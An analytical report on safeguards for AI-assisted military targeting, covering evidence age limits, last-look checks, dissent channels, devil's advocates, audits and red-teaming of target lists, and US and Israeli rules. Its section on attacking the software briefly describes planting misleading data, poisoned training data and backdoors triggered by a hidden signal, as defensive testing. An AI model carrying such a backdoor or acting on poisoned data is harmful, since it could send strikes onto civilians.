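The time limit on evidence has to run from when somebody observed the fact. If it runs from when somebody entered the fact into a record, staff can make a two-year-old judgement look new by copying it into a new record. New evidence also has to be able to show whether the target has changed. A photograph of a warehouse roof taken this morning meets a requirement for evidence from the last 30 days, but it can't show whether the warehouse holds rockets or flour.

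If the evidence about a warehouse's use is 45 days old, an alert would still let the commander proceed, whereas a hard stop would keep the warehouse from the strike planners until an analyst entered a newer observation. Alerts are flexible and easy to add, but people under pressure can ignore them, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab school strike. A hard stop is more reliable but can make the force miss a time-sensitive target. A compromise is to let a second, named officer lift the block with a written reason. If officers lift it in most cases, the block is effectively an alert, but the force can see this from the records.

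Blocking a strike outright when the evidence is out of date makes most sense for fixed targets, where delay does the least harm. For drone strikes, an equivalent rule would forbid launching until an observer other than the person guiding the weapon has reported the area clear. Troops under fire would need an exception, but a broad one would also have covered the Kabul strike, because the team there believed it was acting in self-defence.

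Designers can also build the software that nominates targets so that it does not recommend a strike when a protected emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent, is present. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that the Pentagon run a pass-or-fail test of whether targeting programs do this. This looks achievable, but it would not protect families and aid workers in ordinary cars, and an enemy could illegally paint the emblem on an ammunition lorry.

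### Counting the strikes a last look averts

A cancelled strike leaves no damage or casualties to investigate, so a force will know how often crews cancel only if they record it. For every planned strike, the record would need to include how long someone watched the target, whether the crew fired, delayed, diverted or cancelled, and why. Delays need following up because if a crew waits for a family to leave and fires an hour later, the final check has saved the family even though the strike went ahead.

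A low number of cancellations could mean that few civilians were visible or that crews failed to notice them. To find out which, a force could have analysts who don't know the outcome re-examine the stored video from a random sample of strikes, frame by frame if necessary. Suppose that crews cancel 60 of 1,000 planned strikes because they see civilians, and the re-examination suggests that crews notice visible civilians 75 percent of the time. Then civilians were visible in about 80 cases, and about 20 of those strikes went ahead. To test whether a dedicated observer reduces that number, the force could assign observers to some crews at random and repeat the exercise for crews with and without one.

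Because video cannot show people indoors, investigators have to account for them by comparing the collateral damage estimate with what they find on the ground. The US military had apparently not done this systematically. According to a 2018 study co-written by Lewis and quoted in Defense Daily, nobody had ever calibrated the formal estimation process against real-world data. In May 2021, three months before the Kabul strike, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Central Command followed its targeting procedures but that its civilian casualty records might contain errors and omissions. A command needs better records to tell whether its procedures work.

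## Dissent channels and devil's advocates

A final check before a strike cannot save anyone if the person who spots a child on the video keeps quiet or tells someone who has no power to stop the strike. The same is true of an analyst's suspicion that a targeted warehouse holds flour. An armed force can bring such doubts to the commander in four ways.

- A right to object means that anyone working on the warehouse file may say the target is wrong, and nobody may punish them for it. The strike still goes ahead unless the commander changes course.
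- A duty to record objections means that whoever runs the approval meeting must write each objection into the target folder, and the commander must answer it in writing before approving. The nonconcur vote in American vetting comes close, though it does not bind the commander.
- A devil's advocate assigned to each case has to argue that the warehouse is not a valid target, whatever they privately believe. An intelligence officer from another unit, who has not worked on the file and can open the raw reports, would suit the job.
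- A power to halt lets its holder stop the strike until someone more senior has considered the objection. It could belong to the legal adviser, the person guiding the weapon or an observer who watches the video for civilians. It is the only one of the four that works as a hard stop.

The legal adviser could take any of these roles except devil's advocate, because a commander needs to know what the adviser really thinks. Recording the adviser's doubts would take little effort. A power to halt strikes would be a bigger change, since the adviser now only makes recommendations, and commanders might start to treat the fact that the adviser hasn't halted a strike as proof that it is lawful. Sending halted cases to a higher commander with a separate lawyer would reduce that risk. This would work for the warehouse, but for a launcher about to fire, the halt would have to lapse within minutes or it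 would amount to a refusal.

Lawyers also depend on the facts in the file. If a warehouse is listed there as holding rockets, a careful lawyer may well call the strike lawful, so objections to the facts have to come mainly from analysts and crews.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The early research on devil's advocates came from business schools and was encouraging. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups to work on a business case. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacked the other part's plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to offer a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, the group talked until they agreed. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations than consensus did, but people in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work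 together again.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same among middle managers, and found that the methods took less time with practice. Part of the benefit may come from making better use of what each member knows. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups with organised conflict produced better recommendations than their average member would have, while consensus groups did not. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged advice from an expert. An officer with a software recommendation on the screen is in a similar position to someone receiving that expert's advice.

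In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments that, unlike those, compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Everyone favoured a low sum. The researchers scripted the messages that each person saw, and in some groups one member appeared to argue for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

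In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested ways to make a devil's advocate more effective. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed in scripted objections. Some groups believed the accomplice was a sincere dissenter, and others believed the accomplice was a devil's advocate. Some of those with a devil's advocate also learned whether the advocate privately agreed with the objections. People who faced sincere dissent came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any version of the devil's advocate. Knowing that the advocate agreed with the objections made no difference, so asking someone to play the role was apparently enough to weaken the effect of their dissent.

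This result is a serious problem for a rule that assigns an advocate to every case, but it has limits. The supposedly sincere dissenter was also following a script, so the effect depended on whether people believed the dissent was sincere. The researchers counted thoughts and solutions, whereas a targeting officer has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. A longer list of ideas about the warehouse helps only if it includes the possibility that the building is a flour mill.

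Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and the group could find the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever succeeded, and groups that began with a disagreement did better. Analysts reviewing a target folder can have the same problem if one knows about the flour deliveries and another knows that the phone list is out of date.

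A devil's advocate may work best alongside real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them played devil's advocate. The role may have made doubters feel freer to speak.

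A voluntary objection is also statistical evidence that a nomination is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that an analyst objects to 30 of the wrong ones and 27 of the right ones. A nomination the analyst objects to then has about a 53 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent for all nominations. Because a devil's advocate objects to all 1,000, the commander has to judge each of those objections by its content alone.

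### Dissent by software

A program that argues against nominations would spare officers the social risk of dissenting. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot in a similar role with 350 people in 120 groups, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A statistical model gave each group a recommendation. In most groups, the chatbot then challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion, once at the start of the discussion or throughout it.

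Only the chatbot that challenged the recommendation throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot. But those groups were not significantly less likely to follow the model when it was wrong, which is the most important error to prevent in targeting. Some participants tired of the chatbot's repeated arguments and ignored it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and current language models argue far better, but one that reads only the target folder will still inherit the folder's errors.

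Disagreement between programs may be more useful than a program that always objects. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people relied too heavily on a panel of AI advisers when it was unanimous, and less so when a minority dissented. The tasks were short, and most participants were online workers in Asia. In the warehouse case, a force could run two programs built on different data and show the officer where they disagree.

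### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israeli military intelligence has the best-known standing devil's advocate. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli intelligence still considered war improbable. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, found that Israel's leaders had received only one assessment, from military intelligence, and called for competing ones. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post by a former deputy foreign minister, this led to a review department known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". American agencies also tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme after the war, an effort that Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes as largely unknown.

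The office examines intelligence assessments rather than individual targets. It writes papers for senior officers and political leaders and argues its case in internal discussions. Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* quotes the scholar Eyal Pascovich, who notes that devil's advocates sometimes present a contrary assessment artificially, to encourage doubt. Readers may therefore not know whether a warning is sincere, which is the weakness Nemeth found.

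The devil's advocate office was right about at least one serious danger before 2023. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did.

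In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the head of the office warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to an Israeli television report recounted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated the argument the next day at a debate before the head of military intelligence. The prevailing view was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, but the officer argued that Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority gave Hamas a reason to act.

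The notes went to decision-makers throughout the army and the political leadership, so the channel worked. But this account comes from a letter the officer wrote after the attack, and the quoted parts give a motive for a confrontation but no date or method. It would also help to know how many of the office's other warnings were false alarms, because leaders who receive a contrary paper on most subjects have to decide which ones to act on.

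The Jerusalem Post article blames the office's position. It reported to the head of military intelligence, whose assessments it was supposed to criticise and on whom its officers depended for promotion. It stayed small while the collection units grew, and its staff relied mainly on finished summaries instead of raw intelligence, so they had the same problem as the second analyst who reads the first one's conclusions. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* goes further, arguing that even with the office, Israeli intelligence had no effective institutional process for questioning assumptions. The head of military intelligence strengthened the office after the attack. The former minister wants an independent body outside the defence establishment, with access to all the raw data and a duty to report to a parliamentary committee.

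A strike cell could easily copy parts of that proposal. Someone outside the strike commander's chain of command could write the devil's advocate's performance reports, and the advocate could have access to the original intercepts and video. The number of targets is a harder problem. The Israeli office could spend weeks on a single assumption, but if advocates in a strike cell spent just 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, the force would need 42 of them working eight-hour shifts.

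### Whistleblower protections in the HALO Act

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a U.S. Senate bill, would require the Secretary of Defense to update whistleblower protections so that people whose objections about AI have failed inside a command can take them elsewhere. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026 and, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*, reportedly aimed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

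Section 8 would let anyone who develops, assesses, deploys, operates or uses AI for military or intelligence purposes report concerns about safety, privacy, civil liberties or breaches of the act to "relevant oversight officials". The Secretary would have to set up procedures for anonymous complaints "when appropriate", for confidential reports, and for investigating and correcting misuse. The changes would have to comply with existing whistleblower laws for service members, civilian employees, intelligence staff and contractors.

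The protection of confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law or government ethics", but the sentence does not specify whose misconduct it means. The exception is narrow if it means the whistleblower's, but if it means the misconduct in the report, an analyst who reports an unlawful strike would lose confidentiality because the allegation is serious. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to specify whose misconduct counts.

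The bill would exempt a system from several sections, including the one on design and record-keeping, if the system's sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. Section 8 would still apply, so an analyst who worked with such a system could report concerns about it.

These protections would help mainly after a strike or between strikes. Section 8 gives nobody the power to halt an attack and sets no deadline for an investigation, so a report about an imminent strike could easily come too late to stop it. A report could still prevent later mistakes, for example if an analyst disclosed that staff were routinely deleting objections from target folders.

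Existing protections have also involved persistent delays and uneven enforcement across agencies, according to *Whistleblower Laws and the Military* (2025). The board that hears retaliation appeals from civilian employees lacked a quorum for five years and had 3,793 pending cases when it resumed work in 2022. A separate House proposal, described in the law-firm note *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), would create a programme for reporting AI incidents with protected disclosures, but it leaves many details vague.

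### Ritual and careers

Sceptics object that assigned dissent turns into a ritual and that sincere dissent ends people's careers. If both are true, devil's advocates in a force will raise objections that nobody heeds, and everyone else will stay silent.

The experiments give some evidence that a devil's advocate can make people defend their original view more firmly, so a commander who has heard the case against a target may approve it with unjustified confidence. It is less clear that repetition turns the role into a formality. The middle managers who practised it got faster, either because they had become more skilled or because they were cutting corners, and no experiment described here lasted for hundreds of cases.

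Israeli advocates depended for promotion on the officer they criticised, which is an obvious deterrent. Even an assigned advocate may suffer socially. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that the role can threaten a person's acceptance in the group. Fear also makes objections less useful to a commander who wants to catch errors, because fewer are raised. If fear led the analyst in the earlier example to raise half as many objections, each would be just as informative, but together they would expose only 15 of the 100 wrong targets instead of 30.

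Anonymity is the usual way to protect junior dissenters, and it has had mixed results. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one outnumbered "junior". In one condition, the junior could privately message a chatbot, which reworded the messages and posted them among its own counterarguments to hide their source from the seniors. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. When the chatbot posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved. The experiment did not test whether the groups decided correctly. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a strike cell, because if only one analyst has read the phone records, everyone will know who raised an objection about them.

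It may be better to collect doubts before anyone has to contradict the group. Before hearing the commander's view, each analyst, the lawyer and the video observer could privately record how likely they think it is that the target is wrong, and why. The commander would then ask the most doubtful person to explain. This makes objecting a normal part of the job and brings out facts that only one person knows. The commander should probably not call that person the devil's advocate, given the label's effect in Nemeth's experiment. A force could keep assigned advocates for cases where everyone agrees but the evidence consists only of correlations, as with the warehouse.

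Private estimates would not protect someone whose commander resents the answer. The duty to record protects that person better than a bare right to object, because a commander who has to give a written reason for overruling an analyst leaves evidence for an investigator. But commanders who dislike leaving such evidence may discourage people from raising doubts in writing. An officer with the power to halt doesn't have to persuade the commander, but will be easy to blame if a mistaken halt lets a rocket launcher escape. A force that wants officers to use this power has to let some mistaken halts go unpunished.

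### Records of dissent

To learn whether dissent changes decisions, a force has to record each person's judgement before the discussion as well as the final decision. For each objection, it also has to record the time, the reason, who received it, the reply, and whether the commander approved, delayed, changed or cancelled the strike. Without the time, an objection that someone added to the file after the weapon's release could look like one raised at the meeting.

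To judge whether devil's advocates catch errors, investigators need to know how many of the refused targets were wrong, as well as how many strikes were cancelled. Suppose a force assigns an advocate to a random half of 2,000 nominations, and commanders refuse 40 targets without an advocate and 70 with one. Analysts would have to keep watching the refused targets to find out what they were. If 10 percent of all nominations are wrong and only about three of the 30 extra refusals turn out to be wrong targets, the advocates did no better than refusing 30 at random. If 20 turn out to be wrong, the advocates are clearly catching errors. Investigators should also compare strikes that went ahead over an objection with similar strikes to which nobody objected. If the first group contains many more wrong targets, dissenters were detecting errors and commanders were overruling them.

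The force could test the claim about careers with personnel records. It would compare the promotions and postings of people who objected with those of colleagues who did not but had the same rank, job and earlier ratings. It should look separately at people whose objections proved mistaken, because analysts deciding whether to object don't yet know if they are right.

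## Red-teaming and auditing target lists

A devil's advocate or a worried analyst can challenge only the targets that come up for discussion. A red team also looks for mistakes that nobody has raised. In targeting, the term covers three jobs, which call for different people. One way to divide the work would be:

| What the team attacks | Who does it | When | Power over targets |
|---|---|---|---|
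| The reasoning behind one target | Analysts from outside the file, with a few non-specialists | Before the commander approves it | Advises the commander to reject it |
| A whole list | Auditors who can open the raw reports | Before a campaign, then daily or weekly | Holds every entry that shares a proven error |
| The software | Engineers independent of the supplier | Before first use and after each update | Suspends some or all of the program's nominations |

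The powers to hold and suspend would be new in most forces. Red teams traditionally advise, and whoever asked for the advice can ignore it.

### Attacking one target

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes how to set up a red team. A sponsor sets the question and must be ready to act on the answer. The team ideally has six members, and should include both experts and good analysts who don't know the subject. A "red cell", by contrast, is a group that plays the enemy. It might work out where a rocket unit would hide its rockets.

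Two of the handbook's methods suit the warehouse file. In a quality of information check, the team lists every source and asks whether the file quotes it fairly, whether it is credible, and whether the sources are all of one type. In an assumptions review, the team marks each assumption in the file, including the unstated ones behind phrases such as "experience has shown". The team then asks what supports each one, whether it used to be true but no longer is, and what follows if it is wrong. The team would probably find the assumption that lorries that visit a rocket depot carry rockets to be unsupported.

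The full methods can take several hours. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that outside teams may be too slow for fast-moving events, and offers quicker routines that planners can use on their own work. It also warns that a token challenge can leave people more confident in a flawed plan, because the plan appears to have survived a test.

### Tests of structured techniques

Methods like these are structured analytic techniques, which break an analyst's reasoning into set steps. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, Congress required US intelligence agencies to use them. More than a decade later, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

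One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in favour. In the warehouse case, lorries arriving at night fit both rockets and flour, so the analyst would set that item aside.

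*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, had just learned the method and had to use it. All 50 judged which of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, a fictional detainee belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues, such as the detainee's age and language, with figures for how common each trait was in each tribe. The task resembles what targeting software does when it infers from someone's habits that the person is a fighter. The researchers calculated that the detainee had a 54 percent chance of being hostile.

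Analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and those who did not were off by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The method made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but did not make their final judgements more accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped more. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent among analysts who used the method and 154 percent among the rest. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent, and then averaging the figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the benefit came from extreme answers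 cancelling out. But averaging the analysts' figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not.

This was a single paper exercise with fairly junior analysts. All of them had the four possible answers in front of them, and even the comparison group had been told to consider every hypothesis, so the results could not show whether a structured method helps when nobody has thought of the flour mill. Still, they suggest that a force with an hour to spare might do better to collect independent probabilities from three people than to put one person through an eight-step routine.

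In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued more broadly that the techniques push judgments in one direction to counter a bias without checking that the analysts have it. They also argued that the techniques neglect noise, the random variation between people who judge the same evidence. Earlier work by Mandel and Barnes had found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so a warning against overconfidence could have made them worse. A red team might similarly worsen targeting officers' decisions if it simply made them refuse more targets, whether sound or not.

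Gustafson defends the techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that even if the gains in accuracy are modest, a structured assessment leaves a record that others can review. An auditor needs such a record to find out why someone listed the warehouse.

### Auditing by sample

To audit a list, staff draw entries at random and rebuild each case from the raw reports, preferably without seeing the software's score. If a share *e* of the list is wrong, the chance that *n* random entries include at least one error is

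1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If 10 percent of the entries on a target list are wrong, an auditor who checks 29 randomly chosen entries has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only 1 percent are wrong, the auditor needs to check 299 entries for the same chance. A sample of 29 with no errors is therefore weak reassurance, since the true error rate could still be close to 10 percent.

Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. For a margin of error *m* at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the number of entries is roughly

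1.96² × *e* × (1 − *e*) / *m*².

To estimate an error rate of around 10 percent to within three percentage points at 95 percent confidence, auditors need a random sample of about 384 targets from a long list. For a list of only 1,000, they need about 278, because the sample covers a large share of the list.

Commanders should decide beforehand what audit result will stop the strikes. Suppose the rule is to suspend a list if a sample of 29 targets contains any error. This would catch 95 percent of lists in which one target in ten is wrong, but it would also suspend about a quarter of lists in which only one in a hundred is wrong. Requiring two errors would reduce those unneeded suspensions to about 3 percent, but it would miss a fifth of the lists in which one target in ten is wrong.

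Auditing a sample of a target list, as the Israeli military reportedly did with output from Lavender, estimates the list's error rate but doesn't identify the wrong entries outside the sample. In a list of 1,000 targets with 100 errors, a sample of 278 would turn up about 28. A commander who removed those and attacked the rest would still hit about 72 wrong targets, and would have known the approximate number in advance.

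Auditors can do more when errors have a common cause. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 entries depend on the rocket unit's outdated phone list, and that 72 of those are wrong. The sample would include about 33 of the 120, and about 20 of these would be wrong, so auditors would almost certainly notice the pattern. Holding all 120 would remove 72 of the list's 100 errors and delay 48 real targets until someone found better evidence. About 3 percent of the remaining 880 entries would be wrong. If the errors had nothing in common, auditors would have to check every entry to find the errors outside the sample.

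Each kind of target also needs its own sample, because the overall error rate can be much lower than the rate for one kind. If 10 percent of a list's entries are wrong, the rate might be 2 percent for launchers and 40 percent for private homes.

### Attacking the software

Testers can feed the program misleading data of the kind an enemy might plant. In a copy of the database, they could change the recorded locations of two of the rocket unit's phones to a school and see whether the program nominates the school. They can also try data that is merely unusual, such as the movements of thousands of families fleeing a town at night, which may resemble those of fighters.

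Some weaknesses are already in the model when the force receives it. Someone may have poisoned its training data or hidden a backdoor that changes its behaviour when a particular signal appears. Testers who don't know the signal are unlikely to trigger the backdoor, so they also need records of where the model and its data came from.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether Pentagon rules for buying software would produce such records. They followed an invented AI programme and a conventional one through the planning stage. The core rules covered general cybersecurity but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing model versions, and what to do when performance drifts as conditions change. Separate Pentagon guidance fills some of the gaps, but each programme office has to work out how to apply it.

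If a software test shows that the program fails when many people are fleeing, testers with the power to suspend nominations could block nominations made in those conditions until engineers fix the fault. The test cannot establish whether a particular warehouse holds rockets.

### Planting false nominations

A force can test its reviewers by secretly adding nominations it knows are wrong to their queue. For example, it might plant a file on a real flour mill, with lorry and phone data that make the mill look like a rocket store. If an officer approves it, the system records a miss. These planted cases, or seeds, need a hard stop that keeps them from reaching the strike planners.

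Airports have long tested their screeners in a similar way. X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and screeners learn whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted items. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

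A high score may partly reflect unrealistic seeds. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images that showed the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8 percent of those that showed it in a bag. Targeting officers who learned to recognise planted folders would score well and still approve real mistakes.

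It also matters who runs the test. In 2015 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) paid a contractor to repeat its covert tests, in which people try to carry banned items through the checkpoint, at 40 airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that screeners at most of these airports did worse in the contractor's tests than in those by local staff. Nearly 14 percent of airports also reported no data on the planted X-ray images in 2013. Screeners did even worse against undercover federal teams, who got weapons or explosives past them 95 percent of the time in tests reported in 2015, according to Good Morning America. That figure is a good reason not to rely on seeds alone, although it is not comparable with the European one because the teams were testing the whole checkpoint.

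Seeds might also keep reviewers alert by giving them errors to find more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested this idea in two small laboratory experiments modelled on breast screening. Extra cases raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. Participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe also describe studies of baggage and cervical cancer screening in which bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability, though such effects wear off within a few dozen cases.

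How closely seeds resemble real errors seems to matter. Chen and Howe recount an experiment in which a water bottle that appeared often did not help people find a gun that appeared rarely. So folders with outdated phone lists may not prepare an officer to catch a mistranslated phone call. A force should also plant folders of known military targets to identify officers who have become so suspicious that they refuse those too.

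Reviewing fifty false seeds at ten minutes each would take a little over one eight-hour shift. If officers refused 35 of them, the force could estimate that its officers catch 70 percent of such errors, give or take 13 points. That estimate is precise enough to show that a process is failing, but an individual officer who saw only five of the seeds could not be judged on them.

### Red teams in a fast campaign

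Red teams can't fully review enough individual targets to matter. If a team of six needs three hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 2,250 people working eight-hour shifts. One six-person team position, staffed around the clock, would review eight a day.

Sampling takes much less work than checking the whole list, because its precision depends mainly on the number of entries checked and very little on the length of the list. If auditors could recheck an entry in half an hour, which may be optimistic, 18 people could recheck 278 entries in one shift. Planners also prepare many of the opening targets long before a war, when there is time to audit them. Once the war has started, an audit that comes too late for one day's targets can still prevent the same mistake the next day, if somebody has the authority to hold the affected entries.

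This does not fully answer the opponents' argument about scale. Even after auditors found the outdated phone list, 28 of the 880 targets would still be wrong, while the slower force in the opponents' example made 10 mistakes a day. An audit could justify capping the number of strikes, or banning strikes on any category of target that nobody has sampled recently, but the force would have to accept losing some speed.

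### What a force would have to publish

The Air Force inspector general recommended a red team after the Kabul strike, and US policy calls for red teams as well. Outsiders can judge whether such teams work only if forces publish results:

- the number of entries audited, how staff chose them, and the error rate with its margin, for each type of target and version of the software
- how auditors established the truth, since a desk review may repeat the errors in the file
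- the share of false seeds that officers approved and of sound ones that they refused, and who designed the test
- the number of targets that commanders removed or held because of the findings, how long this took, and how often they overruled the team.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of the disguises that fool a targeting program would help an enemy. The GAO left covert test results out of a public report on airport security for similar reasons. An overall error rate from a finished campaign would reveal much less. Where even that is too sensitive, auditors with security clearance could report whether the force corrected the faults they found. Somebody should check this because an agency may not do so itself. Grover found, for example, that the TSA did not track whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from its covert airport tests.

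## Which safeguards have been adopted, and by whom

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel and NATO have published no minimum time for reviewing a nomination and no hard limit on how many nominations one officer may decide. Versions of the other safeguards exist, but many are in documents that a commander or a minister can set aside. How easily they can do so depends on the kind of document:

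- A law, such as a treaty or an act of Congress, binds the government until a legislature changes it or the state leaves the treaty.
- A binding policy is an order from a minister or a senior commander. Everyone below has to follow it, but the same office can rewrite it without a vote.
- Doctrine describes how a force does its work. Commanders should follow it but may depart from it when they judge that circumstances require it.
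- A statement of intent is a political promise. An officer who ignores one has not disobeyed an order.

These are the closest public equivalents to each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Closest public equivalent | Force | Does it cover nominations by software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | None | None | No |
| Limit on cases per reviewer | US guideline of about twenty candidates per vetting session | Guideline within a binding policy | Yes, but commanders can skip vetting |
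| Independent corroboration | Duty to verify targets (Additional Protocol I) | Law | Yes, but it sets no number of sources |
| Independent corroboration | Israeli requirement for analysts to examine targets independently | Military orders, unpublished | Yes, according to the Israeli military |
| Last look | Duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful (Additional Protocol I) | Law | Yes |
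| Last look | US revalidation before an attack | Doctrine | Yes, but it concentrates on the target, not the people nearby |
| Dissent channel | US nonconcur vote | Binding policy and doctrine | Yes, but the commander can overrule it |
| Dissent channel | National veto, or "red card", in coalition air campaigns | National orders | Yes, for that nation's own aircraft |
| Devil's advocate | Israeli military intelligence's review office | Standing office | No, it reviews intelligence assessments |
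| Red-teaming | US civilian harm plan of 2022 | Binding policy | Yes, as part of targeting in general |

### Treaty law and a European exemption

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to verify targets, also comes closest in law to requiring a last look before a strike. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A crew that sees a child on the video may therefore have to stop, but the article does not specify when anyone must check for civilians. Britain and the Netherlands have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, although lawyers generally consider its basic precautions binding on them too.

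The article applies equally to a warehouse nominated by a program and one found by an analyst. It is very general, and legislators elsewhere have been more specific. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a two-analyst rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border forces. But the act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the rule does not protect people whom targeting software picks out.

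### American targeting rules and Directive 3000.09

American rules on vetting and validation also apply regardless of who or what proposed the target. Neither the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards, which are an instruction to the commands, nor their 2018 doctrine publication requires anything extra for a target nominated by a machine, such as the program's error rate on similar buildings. Both documents predate the earliest use of Maven in targeting that Just Security mentions, which was in the 2019 operation that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

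The age of the targeting rules matters because they were written for a large staff. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. An AI system may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. An army could therefore keep its targeting rules unchanged and still lose some of these checks because fewer people handle each file.

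Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Some of these point out possible targets to their operators, so the directive can cover recognition software inside a missile launcher. The same software on an analyst's screen at headquarters is a planning tool, not a weapon, however many targets it proposes. The directive has no comparable rules for such tools, which is its main gap for decision-support systems.

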